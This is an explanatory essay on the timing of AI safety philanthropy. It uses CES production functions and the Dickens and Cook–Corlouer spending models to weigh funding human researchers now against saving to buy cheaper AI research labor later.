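# When to spend on AI safety research if AI can replace human researchers

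## The choice between spending now and saving for later

A funder with $100 million for AI safety research can pay human researchers this year, or invest the money and buy research from AI models in two years. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, spending now pays for 200 people for a year. Waiting might buy many times as much work, but that work might come too late to change how anyone builds dangerous systems. Philanthropists have long debated whether to give now or later. This case is unusual because money spent later may buy a different kind of labor.

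AI research labor, meaning research work done by AI models, is already in use. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the AI company Anthropic found that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Buyers of AI research labor pay for compute, the computing power that runs the models, in the form of chips, rented machine time or paid use of a model.

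A funder can also buy AI research labor today. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of the safety organization Apollo Research, proposes doing this through a series of increasingly large grants. In one example, a team first receives $5 million for a year, with $2 million for salaries and overhead and $3 million for compute. If the team can show that more spending yields more safety on an agreed measure, it receives $14 million and then $108 million, of which $100 million pays for running the automated work. The post acknowledges that teams may learn to raise the measure without making anything safer, and says that a program where this keeps happening should probably end.

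### Safety research and who pays for it

The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* frames the aims of AI safety research as two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. For example, a monitor that checks an AI agent's actions and blocks harmful ones addresses the first question, while a training method that leaves a model with no inclination to deceive its users addresses the second.

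Foundations pay for much of this work outside the AI companies. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The thirteen funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) together expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though this sum counts some grants twice. The example's $100 million is a little over 5% of that total. Research groups often combine money from several funders. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the nonprofit's principal supporters.

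AI companies spend compute on research as well as money on salaries. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation as one of its three measurements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, in one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of the company's research and development compute went to safety work and about 12 percent to AI-driven research and development. The 6 percent is a poor measure of total effort because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, a caveat that IT之家 attributes to Anthropic.

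Governments spend less, often jointly with the other two. In February 2026, the UK government announced £27 million for the Alignment Project, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The project makes grants of up to £1 million each.

A foundation can save by holding shares or bonds. A company cannot store an hour of machine time, so it chooses how to use its machines in each period. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that splits its compute among safety research, research into more capable models, and service to customers. A regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. In this model, the regulator therefore also affects when safety research happens, although it buys none.

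### What decides the matter

The post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* calls the question of how much to spend now "really complicated". The answer depends on several factors. Money held in reserve earns a return, so $100 million invested at 5 percent a year grows to about $110 million in two years. The price of research also changes, and AI research labor is already cheap in some settings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes 800 hours of automated safety research for roughly $18,000 in compute. Research has diminishing returns within any one period, because funders tend to pick the best projects first and extra workers duplicate one another's efforts. A good method found this year can make every later researcher more productive. Money saved for later may come too late, either because a catastrophe has happened or because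 developers have already settled how they will build the dangerous systems. Other funders may pay for the best later projects anyway, whether from the wealth that Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate or from the tens of billions of dollars that, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend within several years.

People weigh these considerations very differently. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports, with some suspicion, a common argument for waiting, which is that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time", when AI systems do most of the research, and that present work matters little. Coefficient Giving holds that resources today are worth more than resources in two years, because organizations need calendar time to hire, expand and plan. This argument is strong for human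 organizations but weaker for money that will rent AI models, because a buyer can rent many more of them within a day. However, somebody must first have built a research process worth scaling up.

### Two kinds of substitution

Much of the disagreement depends on whether computing power can replace researchers, which involves two separate questions. One is whether AI research labor can replace human researchers. The other is whether experiment compute, which is used to train and test models in experiments, can replace thinking by people or AI models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats research effort as the product of three inputs: human researchers, AI researchers that run on inference compute (compute for running existing models), and experiment compute.

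A hypothetical safety team of ten people designs tests of a monitor. Each test involves training a model to misbehave and costs $50,000 in compute, so the team's monthly compute budget of $1 million covers 20 tests. If AI agents could do all of the team's work at a hundredth of the cost, they could design 2,000 tests a month for the price of the old salaries, but the compute budget would still cover only 20. The team would gain only to the extent that more thinking can substitute for more experiments. The gain may be large if the agents can pick the 20 most informative designs out of 2,000, or learn as much from a $5,000 test as from a $50,000 one, but it is close to zero if they can do neither.

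Conversely, experiment compute could replace some human thinking even if AI research labor can't replace human researchers. For example, a team might be able to test a thousand settings for its monitor instead of reasoning out the right one, while only people can judge whether a new definition of deception makes sense.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the first of these cases as an equation. Total research labor is

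L = H + A·K/c

where H is the number of human researchers, K is inference compute, A is the quality of the algorithms and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. The plus sign expresses perfect replacement: 100 people and 9,900 AI copies make 10,000 researchers. This total then enters a second formula together with experiment compute, and how well labor and experiment compute replace each other is a separate number in that formula.

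There are reasonable arguments on both sides about how far research labor can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that more labor can mean better ideas, more careful selection of experiments and smaller trial runs, while skeptics answer that ideas eventually need testing at a scale that takes a lot of compute. In principle, labor could replace compute without limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) mentions a toy case in which AI researchers are so numerous that they work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no experiments, though nobody expects this in practice. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that the benefit of more compute for experiments and data collection depends on the field. A proof about a monitoring scheme may need no experiments, whereas testing a claim about how large models behave after months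 of use requires large models and perhaps months of running them.

### The CES formula

Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula that gives the output from a set of inputs. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay the same. If a laboratory of 20 people completes 40 studies a year and one more person brings the total to 41, that person's marginal product is one study a year.

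The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how readily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of inputs that a cost-minimizing buyer uses when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If AI research labor becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human labor, the buyer raises the ratio of AI to human labor by about 2 percent when σ = 2 and by about half a percent when σ = 0.5. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. With complements, the scarce input limits output however much there is of the other.

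The CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, has the same σ at every mix of inputs. For human research labor H and AI research labor M it reads

R = [aH^ρ + (1−a)M^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

where R is research output and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on human labor. The parameter ρ (rho) is at most 1 and expresses the same thing as σ on another scale: ρ is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. The marginal product of AI labor is (1−a)(R/M)^(1/σ). As M grows against a fixed H, the ratio R/M shrinks, and the exponent 1/σ makes the marginal product fall steeply when σ is small and gently when it is large.

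Three values of σ are useful reference points. When σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, so a fourth pair of bicycle wheels adds nothing if there are only three frames. When σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = H^a·M^(1−a), in which each input's share of total cost stays the same when prices change. Restaurants would fit this case if they responded to a doubling of rents by using half as much floor space per waiter, which would keep rent's share of costs constant. When σ is infinite, the inputs are perfect substitutes, like petrol from two filling stations, and the buyer uses only the one that gives the same result for less money.

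The table uses equal weights (a = 0.5) and starts from one unit of each input, which give an output of 1. The middle columns show output when AI labor grows and human labor stays fixed. The last column shows AI labor's share of a cost-minimizing budget, initially one half, after its price falls to a tenth of its original level.

| σ | ρ | Output, AI labor ×10 | Output, AI labor ×100 | Ceiling on output | AI share of budget |
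|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 24% |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 33% |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | none | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | none | 91% |
| ∞ | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 | none | 100% |

The same arithmetic applies to the other kind of substitution, with experiment compute as the fixed input and total research labor as the growing one. In the earlier example, 100 people gain 9,900 AI colleagues, each a perfect replacement for a person, so research labor grows a hundredfold. Research output only doubles if σ between research labor and experiment compute is 0.5, but it rises thirtyfold if σ is 2. An estimate of σ is therefore of little use unless we know which two inputs it refers to.

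Figures this far apart are also a reason for some distrust of the formula. Forethought notes that economists usually estimate σ where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, and that nobody has tested the CES function over changes of several orders of magnitude. These estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Tadepalli (2026) makes a related objection in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which is that models that measure all research labor on a single scale imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

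Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and leaves experiment compute out of the model. σ between human and AI labor then depends on how many tasks AI can do. With 100 human researchers, AI labor equal to 300 more, and an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks (the paper's calibrated value), output is equivalent to about 315 researchers if AI can do half the tasks. Even unlimited AI labor could not raise it above about 590, because people must still do the other half. Once AI can do three quarters of the tasks, output reaches 400, the sum of human and AI labor. Beyond that point, with the same amounts of labor, people and AI models are perfect substitutes, even though up to a quarter of the tasks may still require people.

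## Spending schedules in models without automated researchers

Two models of when to spend and when to save predate those that include AI research labor. In both, a funder weighs the return on saved money against the risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before the research is finished. AGI here means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people do. Neither model includes research becoming cheaper simply because time passes, as it would if the price of AI labor fell, so their spending schedules are a baseline for judging what automation changes.

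### Dickens's ten-year periods

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, set out to check the intuition that a funder who expects AGI soon should spend faster. The model treats all donors to AI safety as one funder with a fixed stock of capital. Once a decade, for two centuries, this funder chooses what share to spend on safety research and invests the rest. When AGI arrives, total research spending either reaches a required amount or falls short. If it falls short, everyone dies. If it is enough, the funder receives a benefit equal to the logarithm of the remaining capital. The funder knows neither the arrival date nor the required amount. Both follow log-normal distributions, in which a value above twice the median is as likely as one below half the median. In symbols, the funder maximizes

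U = Σ p_k · F(S_k) · ln(M_k)

where p_k is the probability that AGI arrives in decade k, S_k is total research spending by then, F(S_k) is the probability that this amount is enough, and M_k is the capital left over. From one decade to the next, capital changes by the factor (1 − s)(1 + r)^10, where s is the share spent and r is the yearly return. At a return of 5 percent, a funder who spends 30 percent of the capital at the start of a decade still ends the decade 14 percent richer.

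The best policy is to spend nothing in any decade when AGI is very unlikely to arrive. Within a few decades of the median date for AGI's arrival, the best rate is about 30 percent of capital per decade, or 3 percent a year, and it falls again if that date passes without AGI. With a median of 2050, which Dickens took from surveys, spending peaks at 3 percent a year. If the median is a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. If it is ten years away, the best rate is 5 percent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 percent afterwards.

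The 5 percent figure is low partly because the funder values leftover money. An earlier version of the model counted only survival, and its best schedules used up the capital much faster. With short timelines and low investment returns, the funder spent its entire remaining budget in or shortly before the decade of greatest risk. Dickens dropped this version because a funder with nothing else to buy will obviously spend heavily on safety. William Kiely objected in a comment that the new version accepts a higher risk of extinction in exchange for more capital afterwards, and that this capital matters very little to an altruist compared with whether humanity survives. His objection seems right for a foundation that aims only to prevent catastrophe, which would make Dickens's spending rates too low for that foundation.

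Dickens's later and simpler model, *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, leaves out the value of leftover money and gives much higher spending rates. In it, a donor wants to give equal amounts each year until AI makes money irrelevant. If that is equally likely to happen in five or ten years, the donor spreads half the fund over five years and half over ten, giving 15 percent of starting wealth in each of the first five years and 5 percent in each of the next five. With a median of seven years, the donor gives about 20 percent of starting wealth at first and less later. The model also leaves out investment returns, which Dickens puts at about 5 percent a year after inflation. One commenter expected 50 to 100 percent from funds that bet on AI, which would be a strong reason to wait. Dickens replied that a few years of such returns are no evidence that they will continue.

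Another commenter on the 2021 model pointed out that AI safety was shorter of people than of money. Dickens answered that labor can't be stored, but people can train and recruit others, which is similar to investing. In an example where the field has 1 percent of the labor it needs, capacity grows 20 percent a year and the median date is 2050, everyone builds capacity until 2050 before starting direct research. Dickens was unsure whether this was the right way to model labor, but the example shows that a high return on waiting, whatever its source, can greatly delay research.

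### Cook and Corlouer's equations

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, replace the ten-year periods with continuous spending and the fixed threshold with a gradual rise in the chance of success. Their single funder pays for research, which includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers, and for influence over AI developers, which includes personal contacts and policy. With M for money, R for the stock of research and I for the stock of influence, the equations are

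dM/dt = r(t)·M − x − y

dR/dt = x^η · R^α + λ·R

dI/dt = y^η′ · I^α′ · c(t) + λ′·I

Here x is yearly spending on research and y is yearly spending on influence. The primes mark the separate constants for influence. The exponent η represents diminishing returns. The exponent α describes how existing work changes the productivity of new spending. Research gets easier as it accumulates if α is positive and harder if α is negative. The constant λ is negative and represents decay, as when findings about today's models become irrelevant to later ones. The factor c(t) represents competition for influence.

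| | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on spending (η) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Effect of doubling the spending rate | 1.23 times the progress | 1.15 times the progress |
| Exponent on the existing stock (α) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Decay per year (λ) | 3% | 25% |
| Progress per dollar as years pass | constant | 1 in 2015, 0.6 in 2022, eventually 0.02 |

The two stocks combine into "preparedness" through a CES function:

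S = [γR^ρ + (1−γ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight γ sets the relative importance of research. Cook and Corlouer choose ρ = 0.3, which corresponds to σ of about 1.4. The inputs that replace each other here are research and influence, and the model has no term for either human or AI labor. The chance of success if AGI arrives at time t is then an S-shaped function of preparedness,

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

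where l sets the steepness of the curve and S₀ is the level at which the chance is one half. The appendix prints Q without the division and gives the decay of influence the wrong sign, but the accompanying descriptions make clear what the authors meant.

Difficulty depends on two inputs, the chance of success if AGI arrived this year and the steepness l. These are 25 percent and 0.2 in the easy case, 10 percent and 0.1 in the medium case, and 4 percent and 0.05 in the hard case. To reach a 50 percent chance of success, the funder needs about 5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case. In the medium case, an extra unit raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points when that chance is 10 percent and by 2.5 points when it is 50 percent. Several of the model's stranger results come from this difference.

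The funder does not know the arrival date and so maximizes an average over all possible dates,

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

where the integral runs from the present onwards and p(t) is the probability density of arrival at time t. The discount rate d, set at 2 percent a year, covers other disasters that would make the work useless. A success in 2100 counts for 21 percent of a success today.

Optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of decisions over time, gives conditions that the best schedule must meet. Each stock has a shadow price, which is how much one more unit of it at a given moment would increase U. On the best schedule, the last dollar adds the same amount to U whether it goes to research, influence or savings. The shadow price of money falls at the rate of return, because a dollar today can grow to more than a dollar later. The shadow price of research tends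 to fall as possible AGI arrival dates pass, because a finding has to exist before AGI arrives to be useful. Cook and Corlouer solve these conditions numerically and warn that their method sometimes fails to find the best schedule.

A simplified case with research alone and no decay shows the trade-off. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten years, and each unit of research adds the same small amount to the chance of success. Research finished today helps whenever AGI arrives, but research finished in five years has only a 50 percent chance of being in time. A dollar saved at 10 percent a year grows to $1.61 in five years, which is worth about $0.81 after accounting for that chance. If the funder spends at the same rate at both times, a saved dollar is therefore worth about a fifth less than a dollar spent now. With diminishing returns of η = 0.3, the two are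 worth the same when the funder spends about 36 percent more per year now than in five years.

### The recommended rates

The table gives the average share of capital that the best schedule spends each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much higher U is under the best schedule than under a constant schedule that spends 2 percent a year on research and 2 percent on influence. The hard row has two ranges because the post gives different figures in different passages.

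| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+37.6%) | 18% (+18.4%) | 15% (+11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39.3%) | 12% (+14.9%) | 10% (+12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12.3%) | 6–8% (+5.9%) | 5–9% (+1.6%) |

The best spending rates run from about 5 to 35 percent a year, split roughly equally between research and influence. Cook and Corlouer estimate that actual spending is at most 3 percent. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, which is under 3 percent if a sixth of its $17.8 billion was meant for AI risk. A funder who spends only the investment returns, keeping the capital constant, does better than the community did. The best schedule typically beats spending only the returns by 5 to 15 percent.

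These gains are relative. With the authors' standard inputs, U is 0.317 on the best schedule, so a 15 percent improvement to reach that level would be a rise of about four percentage points. That is still large for a change in timing alone. Ten times as much money raises U to 0.668, and half as much lowers it to 0.219. A richer funder should also spend a larger share each year, because it can reach the steep part of the success curve quickly, while a poorer one should save until it can afford to reach it.

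These results depend on inputs from 2022. Cook chose the parameter values after "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050 were scenarios, and current estimates of timing may differ from all three. The starting budget of $4 billion was a guess at the share of effective altruist wealth meant for AI risk. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX went bankrupt within weeks of the post. However, thirteen funders expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, nearly half of the model's starting budget. The assumed growth of capital was also high, starting at 20 percent a year and falling toward 8.5 percent. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate, but it stays above the actual rate.

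Cook later varied nearly all the inputs at random. The best fixed spending rate was then 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best schedule with one change of rate spent about 8 percent a year until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These runs used few samples, but they are probably a better guide for a funder without firm views than any single cell of the table. The best rates were still higher than the rate at which funders spent in 2022, but by a factor of about two rather than ten.

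*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast. If a funder who is nearly certain of a 2039 median becomes nearly certain of a 2027 median and changes the schedule to match, U rises by about 40 percent. Switching in the other direction raises it by about 20 percent. A change of less than ten percentage points in the funder's confidence makes almost no difference, so in this model rough agreement about dates is enough to set a spending rate.

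### Late warnings, serial research and long timelines

The main results assume that AGI arrives without notice. Cook and Corlouer also consider a "fire alarm", a reliable warning that AGI is a known, short time away, after which the funder spends part of the remaining money. U is 36 percent higher than without an alarm if the funder spends 10 percent of the remaining money over six months, and 56 percent higher if it spends 20 percent over a year. The best early spending rate is also higher with an alarm, although one might expect the funder to save money for it.

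The model's parameters seem to explain this result. Cook expected panic, secrecy and a shortage of qualified people during the alarm, and set the exponent on research spending in that period at 0.05. Doubling the money in reserve therefore adds only 3.5 percent to research output during the alarm, so there is little reason to save. Doubling the stock of earlier research adds 23 percent, because the few people who can still contribute have more to build on. Like extra wealth, the alarm also moves expected preparedness toward the steep part of the success curve, which makes earlier work more valuable.

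The size of the effect is doubtful. The economist Philip Trammell, who had built earlier models of patient philanthropy, found that how spending before the alarm compares with spending after it depends on the unit of money. Spending ten percent of $4 billion over half a year is a rate of $800 million a year. Counted in millions, this gives 800^0.3 = 7.4 units of research a year under normal returns and 800^0.05 = 1.4 under alarm returns. Counted in billions, it gives 0.94 and 0.99. The choice of unit alone therefore determines whether spending during the alarm is a fifth as productive as ordinary spending or slightly more productive. Cook accepted the criticism, noted that the main results contain no alarm, and later wrote that he had not computed corrected results.

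The alarm is also the closest thing in the model to automated research. Cook described it as a crude way to represent automated science that predictably comes before AGI, and conceded that the main results probably overstate how much it is best to spend early if there will be many good things to buy after the warning. An exponent of 0.05 assumes there will be few. A funder who expects to rent thousands of capable AI researchers in that period would choose a much higher exponent, and might then find that the alarm is a reason to save.

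Another odd result is that spending should be faster when the exponent α is either 0.5 or −0.5 than when it is 0. When α = 0.5, each finding makes the next one cheaper, for instance by splitting a problem into parts that many people can work on at once. When α = −0.5, research is highly serial, so progress depends on a few hard problems that few people can solve. Faster spending makes sense in the parallel case because early research works like an investment. Cook and Corlouer did not expect the serial result and left it for later work.

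A possible explanation follows from the research equation. Without decay, and starting from nothing, the stock of research grows as accumulated effort to the power 1/(1−α). Doubling the effort multiplies research by 4 when α = 0.5 but by only 1.6 when α = −0.5. In the serial case, a larger budget later buys effort when it adds least, which weakens the argument for waiting. However, changing α also changes how productive research is at the start. With a starting stock of 25 units, each dollar is initially five times as productive under α = 0.5 as under α = 0, and a fifth as productive under α = −0.5. The authors call their units semi-arbitrary, so the comparison may reflect the choice of units as much as the difference between serial and parallel work.

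With a median AGI arrival date of 2030, saving for long timelines is the best policy only if success is very unlikely now but reachable within a few decades, the discount rate is low, and influence either stays affordable or matters little. In one example, the chance of success if AGI arrived this year is 0.1 percent, l is 0.1 and d is 0.5 percent. An extra unit of preparedness then adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success now and 2.5 points near the middle of the curve, 250 times as much. The funder therefore gives up on early arrival and saves for cases in which there is time to reach the middle. Conversely, with a median of 2050, a funder should spend heavily at once if research is a poor replacement for influence and influence is quickly becoming expensive.

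A funder who believes in long timelines may still have good reasons to spend now. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that funders cannot always postpone work for later scenarios without any loss. An AI safety community in China, for example, is most valuable if AGI is far off, but would probably take a long time to build. Researchers who prepare for AGI to arrive early can also move to other problems if it comes late.

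Cook and Corlouer address part of this point in an alternative model, where the funder's capacity includes skills, people and trust as well as money. This capacity grows by 40 percent a year at first, slowing toward 20 percent, and the funder can convert it into direct work that soon goes out of date. The best schedule converts up to about 3 percent of capacity a year if the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10 percent if it is 2030. Conversion is heaviest after the most likely arrival date, because capacity grows faster than the probability of arrival falls. The assumed growth rate is high, and slower growth would favor using capacity earlier.

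### Other funders and the price of research

Cook and Corlouer think the model's greatest weakness is how it handles research by outsiders. If academics and companies produce a lot of safety research anyway, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending neither delays AGI nor draws attention that speeds it up. Trammell also objected to the assumption of a single funder, because someone who controls only part of the money has to consider how others will respond, which turns the problem into a game. He warned that the errors he found were large enough to make the quantitative conclusions unreliable. Cook thought it reasonable to assume a single funder when funders share the goal of avoiding catastrophe. The assumption is least reasonable for a funder with $100 million in a field that spends well over a billion dollars a year.

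The models also assume that the returns to spending stay the same over time. Cook and Corlouer doubted this even for human researchers. They noted that funders in 2022 had too few staff to assess proposals and too few projects that could absorb much money, and that grants could relieve both shortages. Returns might then diminish less steeply in later years, but their model keeps the exponent η fixed. Dickens's model has a similar limitation, because a dollar of research spending counts equally toward the required amount in every decade.

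These equations also leave out any fall in the price of research due to outside causes, such as cheaper AI labor. The factor c(t) reduces how much influence a dollar buys as the years pass, but research has no such factor. The price of influence is therefore the only one that depends directly on the date, and it rises. Cook and Corlouer mention that a similar factor could make research cheaper over time, and they expected its omission to have little effect.

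A change in the price of research can have a large effect on the best spending schedule. If P(t) is that price relative to today, the spending term becomes (x/P)^η. The published model sets P to 1 forever. In the simplified case with ten equally likely years, the funder spent 36 percent more per year now than in five years. If cheap AI research labor lowered P to a tenth within those five years, each later dollar would produce about twice as much research, since η is 0.3 and 10^0.3 is about 2. The best schedule would then spend about twice as much per year in five years as now.

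## How substitution changes what a later dollar buys

If AI research labor keeps getting cheaper, a dollar saved now will later buy many more hours of research than it would today. If the number of human researchers hardly changes, how much progress those hours bring depends on how well AI can substitute for human researchers. A two-period model can illustrate this, using round numbers that are not a forecast.

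### One fall in price

In the first period, a research field spends $50 million on human research labor, H, and $50 million on AI research labor, M. Each sum buys one unit, and the units combine in the CES function with equal weights (a = 0.5), so research output R is 1. Before the second period, AI labor becomes 100 times cheaper, so M rises from 1 to 100 while the field still spends $50 million on it. H stays at 1 because the field cannot train more researchers in time. A funder with an extra dollar in the first period can buy research immediately, train people who will work in the second period, or save the dollar to buy AI labor later.

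The value of the saved dollar depends on the marginal product of AI labor. Differentiating R = [aH^ρ + (1−a)M^ρ]^(1/ρ) with respect to M while H stays fixed gives

∂R/∂M = (1/ρ) · [aH^ρ + (1−a)M^ρ]^(1/ρ−1) · (1−a)ρM^(ρ−1)

The two ρ's cancel, and the bracket with its exponent equals R^(1−ρ). Since 1−ρ is the same as 1/σ, this leaves

∂R/∂M = (1−a)(R/M)^(1/σ)

The same steps for human labor give

∂R/∂H = a(R/H)^(1/σ)

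As AI labor grows and the number of people stays fixed, R/M, the output per unit of AI labor, falls. The formula squares this ratio when σ = 0.5 and takes its square root when σ = 2. When σ is infinite, the exponent is zero, so the ratio has no effect. R/H, the output per unit of human labor, rises because the same people now produce more research. An extra person therefore adds more than before, unless AI and human labor are perfect substitutes, in which case they add the same amount as before.

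A later dollar also buys 100 times as many units of AI labor. When σ = 0.5, R/M falls from 1 to 0.0198, so each unit adds 0.0198², or about 0.0004, times as much as before. The 100 units together add about 0.04 times as much as one unit did before. The table gives the results for four values of σ.

| σ | Output after the price falls | Value of one more dollar of AI labor (before = 1) | Gain in output from doubling H | The same gain in units of output |
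|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.04 | 98% | 1.94 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 41% | 4.14 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 55 | 8% | 2.32 |
| ∞ | 50.5 | 100 | 1% | 0.5 |

When human and AI labor are strong complements, cheap AI makes further spending on AI labor in the second period nearly worthless. Suppose people have to read every result before anyone relies on it, and AI agents already produce about as much as those people can read. A hundred times as many agents would mostly add to the backlog of unread results. The $50 million that the field spends anyway brings output to 1.98 out of a maximum of 2, so a saved dollar can add at most 0.02. Early spending that increases later human capacity becomes more valuable, because twice as many readers would nearly double output.

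Doubling human capacity, H, adds the most output when σ is close to 1, where AI labor has already raised output a lot and people still matter for it. The gain is 4.14 units when σ = 1, compared with 1.94 when σ = 0.5. The percentage gain is largest when σ is lowest, but there doubling H nearly doubles a small output. When σ is very high, output is large but people contribute little to it.

Whether the funder should train people or save for AI labor depends on σ. Suppose a dollar of training now provides as much human labor in the second period as a dollar of salaries buys today. Leaving investment returns aside, that dollar then adds 100 times as much output as a dollar saved for AI labor when σ = 0.5, the same amount when σ = 1, and a tenth as much when σ = 2. If training costs ten times as much, it is the better purchase only when σ is below about 0.67. The evidence does not settle which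 row of the table applies. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ for a different pair of inputs, research labor and compute, and get 2.58 or about −0.10, depending on how they measure compute.

### When waiting pays

In the two-period model, the price falls once and money never arrives too late. In practice, prices fall gradually and money can arrive after the automation window has closed. The automation window is the period in which AI can do much of the safety research and the results can still change how developers build dangerous systems.

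Let v(t) be the research value of a dollar spent at time t, r the investment return, and S(t) the probability that the window is still open at that time. A dollar saved until t then has an expected value of

W(t) = v(t) · e^(rt) · S(t)

W grows at the rate v′/v + r − h, where v′/v is the growth rate of research value per dollar, r is the investment return, and h is the hazard, the yearly chance of missing the automation window given that the funder has not missed it yet. The funder therefore gains by waiting as long as v′/v + r exceeds h.

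For example, if research value per dollar doubles every year, its continuous growth rate is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A 5 percent return raises the break-even hazard to 0.74, which over a year means a 52 percent chance of missing the window. After a year, $100 million grows to $105 million and buys as much research as $210 million does today. With a 30 percent chance of missing the window, the expected value of waiting is $147 million, so the funder should wait, but with a 60 percent chance it is $84 million, so the funder should spend now.

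The rule depends on how fast v grows, not on its level, so a low price today is a reason to buy AI labor today, and only further improvement is a reason to wait. The 800 hours of automated safety research cost roughly $18,000 in compute, or about $22 an hour, while a researcher who costs $500,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $250 an hour. If an hour of each is equally useful, a funder should already be buying AI hours. If the price then stays at $22, waiting a year gains only the investment return, which a 5 percent chance of missing the window cancels. A funder who expects the price to halve to $11 next year has a reason to wait, and would have the same reason if it were falling from $1,000 to $500.

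Astronomers worked out a simpler version of this problem in 1999, when the computing power available at a given price doubled every 18 months. A calculation that takes N months on a machine bought now takes N·2^(−s/18) months on one bought s months from now. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues found that a calculation finishes sooner if you wait only when it would take more than 26 months on a machine bought now. For a 41-month calculation, the best choice is to wait a year, which gets it finished about three months earlier than starting at once. If computing power doubled every year, the threshold would be about 17 months.

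An automated safety study that takes a few weeks is far below either threshold, so a funder who wants that one study as early as possible should start it now. The reason to wait is that the same money could pay for two such studies next year. The astronomers' rule also doesn't account for results that arrive too late to be useful, because they knew theirs would be useful whenever the calculation finished.

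### How σ changes the waiting rule

A yearly halving in the price of AI labor doubles research value per dollar only if people and AI are perfect substitutes. Otherwise the extra AI labor lowers its own marginal product. If the price falls at rate g while spending on AI labor stays constant, the value of a dollar of AI labor grows at the rate

v′/v = g · [1 − (1−s)/σ]

where s is the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more AI labor. A falling price therefore raises the value of an AI dollar only if σ is greater than 1−s. In the example, s starts at 0.5, so σ has to be above 0.5.

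Economic data give a rough idea of s for research in general. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) models research as a set of tasks done by either machines or people. In this model, a 1 percent improvement in machines raises the rate of progress by a percentage equal to the machines' share of research spending. Labor accounts for about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD figures, which leaves at most one third for machines. With s at one third, σ would have to exceed two thirds. Jones cautions that much of the remaining third pays for buildings and materials, so s for AI alone is probably smaller and the required σ higher.

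The next table shows the effect of halving the price of AI labor over one year, starting from one unit of each kind of labor. The last column gives the chance of missing the window that would make waiting and spending now equally good, assuming a 5 percent investment return.

| σ | Value of a dollar of AI labor after a year (now = 1) | Value of a saved dollar, with the 5% return | Break-even chance of missing the window |
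|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.93 | none; spending now is better |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 44% |
| ∞ | 2.00 | 2.10 | 52% |

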